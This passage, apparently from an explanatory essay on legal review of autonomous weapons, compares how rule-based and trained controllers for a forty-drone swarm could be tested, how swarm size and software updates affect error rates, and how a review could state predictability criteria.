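| One drone's decisions | The full rules, the reason for each setting, and a check of every case where possible | The training conditions and scoring, proofs for stated ranges of inputs, and tests outside the training conditions |
| The group's behaviour | Simulations and flights with different numbers, spacing and wind, and any theorem whose conditions the rules meet | The same simulations and flights, plus a simulator that played no part in training |
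| Partial faults | An analysis of how each fault affects the rules, followed by tests | Tests with many kinds of half-broken drone |
| Deliberate interference | A search for situations that the rules handle badly | The same search, including automated attempts to find the network's weaknesses |
| Recognition | Error rates in each type of surroundings, and evidence of whether drones err together | The same |
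| Limits and stopping | Proofs and flight tests of the monitors | The same |

The rule-based version has an advantage in the first and third rows, but some of the numbers in its rules, though readable, may be no better justified than trained weights. Verbruggen notes that engineers typically make small changes to a swarm's algorithms, over and over, until the group does what they want. A rule might use a distance of five metres only because four and six looked worse in a simulation.

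Test conditions need to resemble the conditions of use. The ICRC wanted the Geneva text to keep a requirement for testing in realistic and variable environments. A reviewer of the forty drones should therefore ask for test flights over farmland, with traffic and in bad weather, before relying on an error rate of 1 in 100.

### When the swarm changes after review

A review can become outdated if the number of drones changes, even if the drones look the same. If the armed force later expands the swarm from forty drones to sixty, the chance of at least one independent error rises from 33% to 45%, and the worst case from a shared flaw rises from forty wrong attacks to sixty. The number of pairs that could interact more than doubles, from 780 to 1,770. Losing fifteen of the original forty would lower these numbers but might spread the rest too thinly to stay together. A reviewer could allow for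 both changes by approving a range, such as 25 to 60 drones, and requiring tests across it.

Software updates are harder to deal with. If an engineer changes one written rule, the reviewer can see which line is different, but a small change to one drone's rules can greatly alter how the group behaves. Retraining may change most of a network's weights, and the reviewer would learn very little from comparing the old and new ones, so the tests and proofs would have to be repeated. Either kind of update usually goes to every drone, so they would all share any new flaw. On Sari's broad reading, a change to the distant radar might also count as altering the weapon, even if the people who maintain the radar don't know about the review.

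The rate of 1 in 100 comes from tests in which nobody was trying to cause mistakes, and an opponent can change its behavior without warning. An opponent who discovered a shared flaw might be able to trigger it on purpose, and the tested rate would then be useless. The opponent might also launch a swarm, and Verbruggen expects control to be even harder when emergent swarms interact. A reviewer can't inspect the other side's software, so whichever controller the forty drones used, the reviewer wouldn't know how the opposing swarm would behave.

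Liivoja's abstract on Legal Theory Blog lists problems with using predictability as a standard, including the difficulty of setting criteria in advance. It concludes that any future agreement should state what predictability requires. A national review could do this for one weapon by stating the approved software version, number of drones and type of terrain, along with the error rate it relied on. Users could then compare that rate with the error rate in service. If each of the forty drones had an independent 1 in 100 chance of making a wrong attack during a mission, four or more wrong attacks would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. If such a mission occurred in the first month, the armed force should ground the swarm and review it again.
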